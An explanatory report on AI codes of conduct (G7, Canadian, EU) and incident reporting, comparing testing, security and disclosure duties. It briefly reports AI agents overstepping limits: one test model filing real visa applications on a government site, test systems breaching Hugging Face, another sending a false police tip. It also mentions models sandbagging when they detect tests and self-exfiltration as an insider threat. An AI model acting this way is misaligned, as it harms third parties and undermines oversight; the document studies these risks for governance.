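# Codes of conduct for AI developers and national AI incident reporting

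## What codes of conduct and incident reports are for

Governments use AI incident reporting systems and codes of conduct for AI developers to learn about the risks of artificial intelligence and to limit them. A code of conduct is a published set of practices for organisations that build AI, and may be voluntary or tied to a law. An incident reporting system collects accounts of incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Both respond to the fact that developers know far more about how their AI systems behave and fail than the officials who are supposed to protect the public from them.

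In 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave a model the task of filling out a practice copy of a US visa application. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The company made it public in October. Without the report, an official looking at the 20 incomplete forms would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had sent them during a test.

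*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions several things that developers know and outsiders don't: the data that went into a model, the safety problems that came up during its development, and its results on the company's internal tests. Much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping attackers from learning about a weakness. Secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders can't simply repeat the work to check it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

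The gap is widest for systems that a company uses only in-house, which at the leading companies include models more capable than any available to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why these are hard to oversee. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under the law, then demands information about it, judges whether the company complies, and enforces the rules if it doesn't. A regulator who doesn't know that a system exists cannot take the first step. Incident reports help only partly, because they cover failures but not the months of ordinary operation beforehand, which an official would need to see to recognise that something was gradually going wrong.

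What the public learns about AI incidents currently depends largely on who chooses to disclose them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, people learned of that year's incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, by companies that AI systems had broken into, and by government evaluators. The best known of these incidents is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by systems that OpenAI was testing. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. This describes most of what happened in 2026 fairly well, though it is slightly too strong because several jurisdictions have reporting laws.

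Developers, too, can be unaware of incidents involving their own systems. After the OpenAI breach, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some of their own, which *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes as not previously discovered or disclosed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic noticed only in late September. Tests before release can also miss failures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer; the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed. Some failures become visible only in use, and the people who see them are users, customers and bystanders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,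 Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a system in which both developers and users can report, so that information reaches both government and industry.

### Who builds, who uses, and what

An AI *model* is the trained program, and an AI *system* is the model together with everything around it, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A *developer* is an organisation that trains a model or builds a system. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts a system to use, whether or not it built it. A bank that uses a fraud detector it bought is a deployer, while a company that trains a chatbot and runs it for the public is both. This distinction matters for reporting because the deployer usually sees the harm first, but the developer is usually better placed to explain it.

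A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of task, while a narrow model does one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. *Frontier developers* are the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers instead use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, and for some duties also the company's revenue. Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now also improve a model's results by giving it more computing time when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.

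An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code or using websites. This definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.) An agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools to act with. Agents have made the information gap more pressing because their mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's bad answer on a screen. For example, an agent might mistakenly file a form with a government department that doesn't know about the experiment.

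### Codes, laws, standards and safety frameworks

People often use the word "code" loosely for documents that differ in who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

The clearest example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which seven large industrial democracies issued in 2023. Its guidance is voluntary, and the code carries no penalty for developers that decline to endorse it. Companies, universities and public bodies may all endorse it. TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* lists the code's 11 points. The second is that developers should identify and address vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse after a product's release.

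Legislators pass laws, and regulators and courts can penalise anyone who breaks them, whether or not that person or company agreed to them. The European Union has both a law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code linked to it, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act. But the code's stated objectives, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a regulator could in principle find that a developer that followed the code had still broken the law. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had signed by December 2025.

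Technical standards are more detailed than codes of conduct. A code might include a line about testing a model for security flaws before release, while a standard would specify the test procedure, the records to keep and perhaps the passing mark. Standards bodies usually write them with engineers from industry, and a standard becomes compulsory only if a law or contract requires it.

A developer can also publish its own *safety framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks consist mainly of conditional promises. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and monitor use in real time. Each company chooses which risks to cover and where to set the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks vary on both.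 A code can include a commitment to publish a framework, as did the common set of commitments that 16 developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

A *model code* is a template that a government or another body writes for developers to adopt or adapt. The word "model" here does not refer to AI models.

### Reporting systems and databases

An incident reporting system consists of the rules, channels and staff that an authority uses to receive and assess reports, investigate incidents and apply the results. An incident database is a structured, searchable collection of incident records. The two are easily confused because a reporting system often supplies records to a database, but either can exist without the other. For example, a safety agency might take confidential reports and publish nothing. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor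 that software compiles by scanning the news, and no one is required to report to it.

That last kind of collection is limited to what journalists found out. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call independent databases a good first step but say that they often lack the information needed to learn how to prevent similar incidents. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, come from civil society, so few of them have access to the logs. Wei and Heim also looked at nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, and found that eight had reporting arrangements that went beyond independent databases.

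### How a code and a reporting system feed each other

Writing a code of conduct without knowing what has gone wrong is guesswork, and incident reports are only a record unless they change what developers do. The two are therefore meant to be used together. Developers sign up to a code that sets out good practice and commits them to reporting incidents. Their reports show where practice failed, either because someone departed from the code or because the code was not good enough, and the code is then revised using what the reports show.

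Existing codes and guidance already call for incident reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists tracking and reporting serious incidents among the obligations in the safety chapter of the EU code. The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover five stages, from preparation to reporting, and the last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Plans for revising the codes are vaguer. The G7 calls its code a living document, and the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* page promises review and updates "as necessary" in response to rapid technological developments, but it doesn't mention incident reports as a reason for revision. The link from reports back to practice also has the least evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues say that the lack of incident reporting makes it difficult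 to tell how well current safety practices reduce risk.

A hypothetical example shows how a code of conduct and incident reporting would work together. A company builds a triage tool that hospitals use to rank emergency patients by urgency. The company has signed a national code that commits developers to testing accuracy before release, watching for failures afterwards and reporting serious ones to a national office. In testing, the tool agrees with senior doctors 95% of the time, and the company releases it.

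One evening the tool ranks a woman with diabetes near the bottom of the queue. She feels tired and sick but has no chest pain. She is having a heart attack, and people with diabetes are more likely than others to have one without the usual pain. The tool learned from records in which chest pain was the main signal. A nurse catches the error three hours later.

At this point, the hospital doesn't know about the training records, and the company doesn't know about the patient or the delay. The hospital reports the case to the national office, which already has two similar reports from other hospitals that had blamed bad luck. Staff at the office ask the company how the tool performed on diabetic patients. The company never checked, because the code required only a test of overall accuracy, and a score of 95% across all patients could hide a very low score in a small group. The office revises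 the code to say that developers should test separately on groups of patients whose symptoms tend to differ, and that hospitals should record every time staff overrule the ranking. The next company to build a triage tool runs the separate test before release and finds the flaw while it is still cheap to fix.

In a loop like this, the list of reportable events changes along with the code. Bommasani and colleagues describe reporting as an iterative process in which an agency starts with a narrow list, studies the reports it receives and adjusts the list. An office that had never thought to collect cases of delayed treatment would have missed all three reports.

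### Learning and accountability

If the code had always included the separate tests and the company had skipped them to meet a launch date, revising the code would achieve nothing. The natural response would be to hold the company to what it had promised, through a penalty, an order to fix the tool, or compensation for the patient.

Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of a reporting system, *safety learning* and *accountability*. Safety learning means finding out why an incident happened so that developers and deployers can prevent similar ones. Accountability means making someone answer for harm already done. A single system could in theory serve both purposes, but they say such systems are rare because the two tend to require opposite designs.

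Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this as valuable as a safety researcher would. Suppose an engineer at the triage company noticed odd rankings for diabetic patients during testing and ignored them. Her admission would be the most useful sentence in the report to an investigator trying to prevent a recurrence, because it shows that there were warning signs and that the company had no procedure for following them up. It would be just as useful to the patient's lawyer. If the engineer expects her words to be used in court, she or the company's lawyers will make them vaguer.

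Other design choices follow from this one. People report more freely to a body that cannot punish them, but such a body also cannot compel a company to change. Anonymity protects employees who fear for their jobs, but it makes it hard for investigators to ask them follow-up questions.

The conflict has limits, because accountability may prevent harm as well as punish it. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in US states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the prospect of reporting made firms more careful.

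Governments have handled the tension in different ways. In US aviation, pilots and others send voluntary reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates them. The EU has so far relied more on reassurance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the European Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and adds that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

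## What a code of conduct asks of AI developers

Under most codes of conduct, AI developers should work out what could go wrong with a model, test for it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, guard the model against theft, publish what users need to know, and keep monitoring the model after release. The codes differ mainly in precision. Some commitments are so vague that a developer could hardly fail to meet them, while others specify a number of working days or a strength of encryption that an inspector could check. The G7's Hiroshima code, Canada's voluntary code and the European Union's code for general-purpose models show this range.

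### The three texts

The G7 issued its code on 30 October 2023. Seven of its eleven actions concern the AI system itself. Developers should test for risks and reduce them, watch for misuse after release, publish what the system can and can't do, share information about incidents, adopt a risk management policy, secure the system, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The other four concern safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the handling of data. The action on global problems is almost impossible to fail, since a company could cite nearly any health or climate project as evidence.

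The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow the code, and the OECD built a questionnaire for this purpose that organisations answer in public. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questionnaire launched in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. Brookings, a US think tank, counted 39 questions in that version. Early results in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* show that most organisations had set up some form of AI governance, but disclosure about training data was inconsistent and work on marking AI-generated content was at an early stage.

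On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, intended to be easier for small companies, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris metro operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September, and the next full analysis will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. But the answers are still self-reported. If a company ticks a box for outside testing, readers learn what the testers had access to and what they found only if the company adds it.

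Canada's code is slightly older than the G7's. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) was meant as a stopgap until Parliament passed a binding AI law. According to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, the bill for that law died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, which left the voluntary code in place. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists 18 measures in the Canadian code. Some apply to developers, who build and test a system, and others to "managers" (roughly, deployers), who put it into operation, control access to it and monitor it. Extra measures apply to systems open to the public.

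The EU code of 10 July 2025 is much longer. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last alone runs to 40 pages. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in that chapter. Signatories commit to adopt a safety framework (Commitment 1), identify risks (2), analyse them (3), decide whether they are acceptable (4), install safeguards (5), secure the model (6), report on it to the AI Office (7), assign responsibility inside the company (8), report serious incidents (9), and keep further records and publish summaries (10). The AI Office is the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models.

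### Which developers and models a code covers

The hospital triage tool in the earlier example would probably fall outside all three codes because it only ranks patients. Canada's code covers generative systems with general-purpose abilities, the EU code covers general-purpose models, and the G7 code covers "the most advanced AI systems". The Canadian ministry suggests that firms could adapt many of the Canadian code's measures to other high-impact systems.

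The G7 gives no test for "most advanced", so each developer can decide whether the code applies to it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the EU code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models carry "systemic risk". This is the AI Act's term for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A developer would show that it had settled its scope properly by producing a dated list of its models, with the reasons each one does or doesn't count.

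The safety chapter covers models, not the systems companies build around them, although developers should consider foreseeable surrounding software. That matters for AI agents, which rely heavily on the tools around the model. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations in the latest round build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the agent together with its tools, its memory and the systems it connects to. Size doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since one of the organisations taking a wider view is a micro-enterprise that checks what each AI tool could do without human action.

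### Finding the risks

The G7 code lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they test, including weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, bias, and disinformation. Under Canada's code, developers and managers commit to comprehensively assessing "reasonably foreseeable" harms, including harms from malicious use. Neither code includes a method for assessing these risks.

Under the EU code, every developer in scope must examine four risks:

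- that the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier
- that humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- that it enables someone to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers

The developer then lists other possible risks, such as those to public mental health or the environment, decides which are systemic, and writes scenarios for how each could come about. Under Commitment 3, it next analyzes the risks by gathering outside information, testing the model, mapping the routes to harm, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

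The evidence would be the list of candidates, the reasons for dropping some of them, the scenarios and the estimates. An inspector could check these fairly quickly, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had overlooked something.

Canada's code is stricter on bias than the EU safety chapter. Its developers commit to checking training data for potential biases and testing for biased output before release. The EU chapter lists discrimination as a risk to consider rather than as one of the four compulsory risks, so a developer may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and take no further action on it under this chapter.

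### Testing before release, in three wordings

All three codes tell developers to test before release, which makes this duty a good one for comparing them.

| | G7 code | Canada's code | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | "a wide variety of testing methods across a spectrum of tasks and contexts" | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" |
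| When | At "several checkpoints", particularly before release | Before deployment | A full assessment before release, with lighter tests at trigger points that the developer defines |
| Who tests | Insiders and outsiders, with no qualifications given | The developer, with third-party audits for systems open to the public | A qualified internal team and independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
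| Time allowed | Not specified | Not specified | Enough to do the work competently; at least 20 business days is the example for most cases |
| Quality of the tests | Not specified | Includes red-teaming and benchmarking against "recognized standards" | Accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test |
| Records | Regularly updated technical documentation | Not specified for tests | Relevant results, methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

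*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Suppose a company builds a powerful new chatbot. Three of its engineers spend three days trying to get it to give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. It refuses every time, and the company releases it to the public.

Under the G7 code, the company could make a decent case that it took "appropriate measures". Its lack of outside testers is a real gap, but the code doesn't specify how many there should be, what they should be able to do or how long they should have. Under Canada's code, the lack of a third-party audit is a clear failure. Most people would probably say that three days on a single danger don't amount to a "wide variety" of testing, though this is a matter of opinion.

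An inspector using the EU code could raise several concerns. The company appointed no outside evaluators and has no record of looking for any. It spent three days where the code's example is 20, which isn't automatically a breach, but the company would have to explain why three were enough. The engineers also tested only the version that refuses. Under the code, testers should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model knows, and someone may later find a way around it. Samwald and colleagues use the term *elicitation* for the effort to bring out everything a model can do, which includes reducing the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. The testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might realistically misuse the model.

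The EU text even gives indicative qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Most of these points are checkable, in that two inspectors with the same file would usually reach the same verdict.

The code defines "best practice" as what model developers accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without anyone having to redraft the code, but the companies under inspection help to set it. One practical consequence, described in GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, is that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their evaluations difficult to compare. An inspector may be able to confirm that two companies each tested carefully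 and still not know which model is more dangerous.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers' decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing shape a model's safety, and that nothing compels developers to disclose them as decisions. The second claim is somewhat too strong as a description of the code, which requires developers who sign it to justify to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep track of their key decisions in case the office asks. But a company can still explain why it was satisfied after the fourth round of tests without mentioning that it had considered a fifth. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to address that gap.

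### Deciding whether to release

Neither the G7 code nor Canada's sets out a procedure for deciding, from test results, that a model is too dangerous to release. Under the G7 code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the code does not define "unreasonable". Signatories to Canada's code commit to putting the measures needed for safe operation in place before deployment.

Commitment 4 of the EU code requires the developer to define tiers of capability in its safety framework for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Because of that last condition, the developer has to name in advance a result that would change its plans.

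For example, a company might put a model in the first tier for biological risk if it can answer textbook questions about pathogens, and in the second if it helps untrained volunteers complete a difficult laboratory procedure. If its new model falls just short of the second tier, the company can't simply treat this as a pass. The code calls for a safety margin in case the tests missed something, users find ways to improve the model after release, or safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable with that margin included, the company must hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

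An inspector would want to see the tiers, the scores and the reasoning, with dates. The developer must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the results. It must also describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The inspector can't easily establish whether the thresholds are in the right place, because the developer chose them, and a company with lax tiers could still follow its own procedure perfectly.

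### Safeguards and the security of model weights

A safeguard is anything that makes a model less likely to cause harm, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or giving access only to vetted users at first. The G7 code calls for "appropriate" mitigation and Canada's for "proportionate" measures. Under Commitment 5 of the EU code, safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, whether through cleverly worded prompts or further training of the model. The natural evidence for this is a record of such attempts, including those that succeeded. The developer must describe both its safeguards and their limitations to the AI Office.

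Most of these protections disappear if someone steals the model. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's filters. The G7 code recommends in general terms that developers work with weights in a secure environment with limited access and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The measures from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada include a cybersecurity assessment but don't mention weights.

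Under Commitment 6 of the EU code, a developer first states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, which the code defines to include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

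The detailed measures call for the developer to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, review at least every six months who may use them, run background checks on staff who could reach them, and isolate models in closed-off computing environments. The developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change. The register, access logs and reports from simulated attacks would show whether it had carried out the measures. Securing the weights is probably the easiest duty in the three codes to audit, partly because ordinary cybersecurity already has well-established methods.

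### Documents, public reports and labels

Under the G7 code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release that details the system's safety evaluations, limitations and red-teaming results. Under Canada's code, signatories publish information on what a publicly available system can and can't do, and a description of the types of data used to train it.

Under the EU code, developers tell the regulator much more than under the G7 code, but they may publish less. Under Commitment 7, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though the office may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report covers how the developer built the model, how it intends the model to behave, the test results, the reasons for release, available reports from outside evaluators, and plans for the next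 six months. Developers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. They also record each change and the reason for it. Under Commitment 10, they publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the G7 code, though vaguer, would give a citizen a stronger claim to see red-teaming results.

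The other two chapters of the EU's code apply more widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers document each model, share relevant parts of the documentation with companies that build on the model, and give the AI Office information on request. They also adopt a copyright policy, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

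The two older codes cover labelling. The G7 code encourages watermarks (hidden signals in a picture or text that software can detect) and other records of origin, which should identify the service or model but needn't identify the user. Under Canada's code, developers commit to a free and reliable method of detecting their systems' output, starting with audio and video, and managers commit to clearly identifying any system that people could mistake for a human. An inspector could test the detection method on a mix of real and generated clips, including cropped or compressed ones. The EU safety chapter has no labelling commitment because the AI Act covers labelling in separate transparency rules.

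### After release

Under Canada's code, managers watch for harmful uses of a system after its release and tell the developer, who keeps a database of reported incidents and updates the system. The G7 code encourages developers to let users and outsiders report problems, for example by paying people who find weaknesses.

The EU code lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, from user feedback and anonymous reporting channels to searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Its firmest requirement is that developers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain ground rules, and normally may not delay publication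 of their findings for more than 30 business days. Evidence of compliance would include the published selection criteria, a list of the evaluators and what each could access, and a log of reported problems and what the developer did about them.

Under Commitment 9, developers need a process for keeping track of relevant information before an incident occurs. Samwald and colleagues note that information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer hears of the harm. When a serious incident occurs, developers send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. They record who suffered harm, the chain of events, the model's role and their response. They also analyse the underlying causes, including which inputs led to the harmful output and which safeguards failed, and keep the records for at least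 five years.

The code also requires a developer to review its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, and to update the Model Report if the event undermines the case for releasing the model. Both requirements apply even if the incident involved a similar model from another company, but the developer can act only if it hears about the incident, and the other company may have told only the regulator. The G7 code does not specify how developers should revisit their practices after an incident.

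### Who is responsible inside the company

A company with a good testing procedure can still ignore the results if the person who receives them is also under pressure to launch. The G7 and Canadian codes deal with responsibility through general policies and staff training. Under Commitment 8 of the EU code, a developer assigns four tasks: overseeing risk management, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance that the risk management is adequate.

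In the arrangement the code presumes to be sufficient, a board committee provides oversight, and the heads of research or product manage the risks their own work creates. A different senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run research or product development. An internal audit team checks whether the whole system works. The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs.

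This text is detailed but has still needed explanation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation of the commitment and a checklist for dividing up the four tasks. An organisation chart alone would be weak evidence that a developer follows the commitment, since a developer can draw one without changing how it makes decisions. Minutes showing that the board delayed a launch after the risk officer objected would be much more convincing.

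The codes cover protection for staff who raise concerns less than any other duty. The G7 and Canadian codes have no clause on it. The EU code's examples of a "healthy risk culture" include informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not dismissing, demoting or suing people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. However, the firm commitment is only to promote such a culture. EU whistleblower law applies separately, so staff don't depend on the code alone. To check compliance, an inspector could look at anonymous staff surveys, what happened to concerns raised internally, and whether the people who raised them later lost their jobs.

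### Small developers

Many of these duties require the staff and structure of a large company. A start-up with 15 employees may not have an audit department, a board with committees or an executive who can work on risk without also building the product. Working with outside evaluators is also a heavier burden for a start-up, because much of the work of preparing access and answering questions doesn't depend on the company's size.

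The G7 and Canadian codes adjust what they ask only in general terms, by calling for measures in proportion to the risk. This helps small firms only if their products pose little risk. The National Law Review reports that the Canadian government later added practical help by publishing a guide for managers of AI systems in March 2025.

The EU code makes concessions for small and medium-sized companies and for those slightly larger. They may put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and monitoring. One board member can take the place of a risk committee, and a periodic board review can replace an internal audit. A small company still needs someone in senior management to monitor risk, but the code doesn't repeat the rule that this person may not run research or product development. The code gives these companies no general exemption from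 testing or from deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which makes sense because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer.

Another concession applies to companies of any size. If a new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and gives no other reason for concern, its developer can skip outside evaluation before release for that risk. Small firms that trail the leaders may find this concession hard to use, because the developer must know the reference model's inner workings well, including its weights. A large company can usually use one of its own earlier models, but a newcomer would need a suitable open model with enough documentation, since it can't use a competitor's closed one.

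### Open-weight models

Several duties don't make sense for an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer has no reason to guard weights it has published. It can't see how people use copies on their own computers, and it can't reliably filter the answers, because whoever runs a copy can remove the filter. Canada's arrangement, in which the manager of a system tells the developer about problems, is also likely to fail, since the developer may not know who the managers are.

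The EU code makes some allowance for this. The security duties end when the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. One powerful open release can therefore relieve other companies of the duty to protect their weaker models. The transparency chapter's documentation measures don't apply to free and open-source models that meet the AI Act's conditions, unless those models carry systemic risk. Developers can monitor their models using methods that don't require access to users' conversations, such as following public forums and software repositories.

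There is no such substitute for recalling published weights. A company can shut down a faulty chatbot, but it can't retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. The code otherwise relies on staged access, monitoring and withdrawal, so for an open release nearly all the protection depends on the decision to publish. A model's refusals in ordinary conversation are poor evidence that publishing is safe, since anyone with the weights and some skill can train the model to stop refusing. The EU code therefore lists such retraining among the attacks that safeguards should withstand, and a developer planning an open release would need to try it before publishing the weights.

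## What makes a voluntary code binding in practice

The consequences for a developer that ignores a code of conduct can range from bad publicity to a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover. They depend on how the code connects to law and on whether anyone outside the company can discover the lapse. Existing arrangements fall into roughly four levels, based on how binding they are.

| Degree of force | Example | Who can act on a breach | Penalty |
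|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | 2023 White House commitments; 2026 Paris Call | No official body | Damage to reputation |
| Pledge with public reporting | G7 code with the OECD questionnaire | Anyone who reads the answers | Damage to reputation, with better evidence |
| Code that counts as a way to show compliance with a law | EU code | European Commission | Closer scrutiny, and fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
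| Law that makes a developer publish its own framework and follow it | California's SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Pledges, with and without public reporting

When a company makes a bare pledge, it says what it will do, but no official has the job of checking. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did next or report it to the public.

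A pledge can still have indirect legal consequences, because general laws against deceiving the public also cover companies' statements about safety. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. But such an accusation requires a statement specific enough to be false, and many pledges are too vague.

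Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its language on incidents is vague. According to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline, does not define "serious" and does not name who should receive the information.

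The code's text doesn't settle what counts as a timely report or a serious incident. If a signatory's AI agent broke into a hospital's network during a test and the company told the French government four months later, a critic could object that the report wasn't timely. The company could reply that it needed the time to investigate, or that the incident wasn't serious because no patient was harmed. The wording on outside testing is also loose, because developers support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Their commitment to build mechanisms for shutting models down is firmer, and it extends to training and internal use.

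*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies at the signing. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Its supporters could answer that it is meant as a foundation to which governments can add deadlines later. Seven of the nine companies on the Dutch list have also signed the EU code, which does set deadlines for incident reports.

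Public reporting adds some force to a pledge because outsiders can compare what companies report, as they can with the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code. If one company describes its outside testing in detail and a rival answers vaguely, a customer or journalist can ask the rival why. But readers can spot an evasive answer more easily than a false one.

### The EU code as a way to show compliance

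Developers of general-purpose models have duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but the code gives them a simpler way to show compliance. For models with systemic risk, developers may rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write to accompany the law (Article 55, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

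According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company signs the code, the Commission will focus on whether the company follows it. A company that doesn't sign may still end up measuring itself against the code, because it must demonstrate compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

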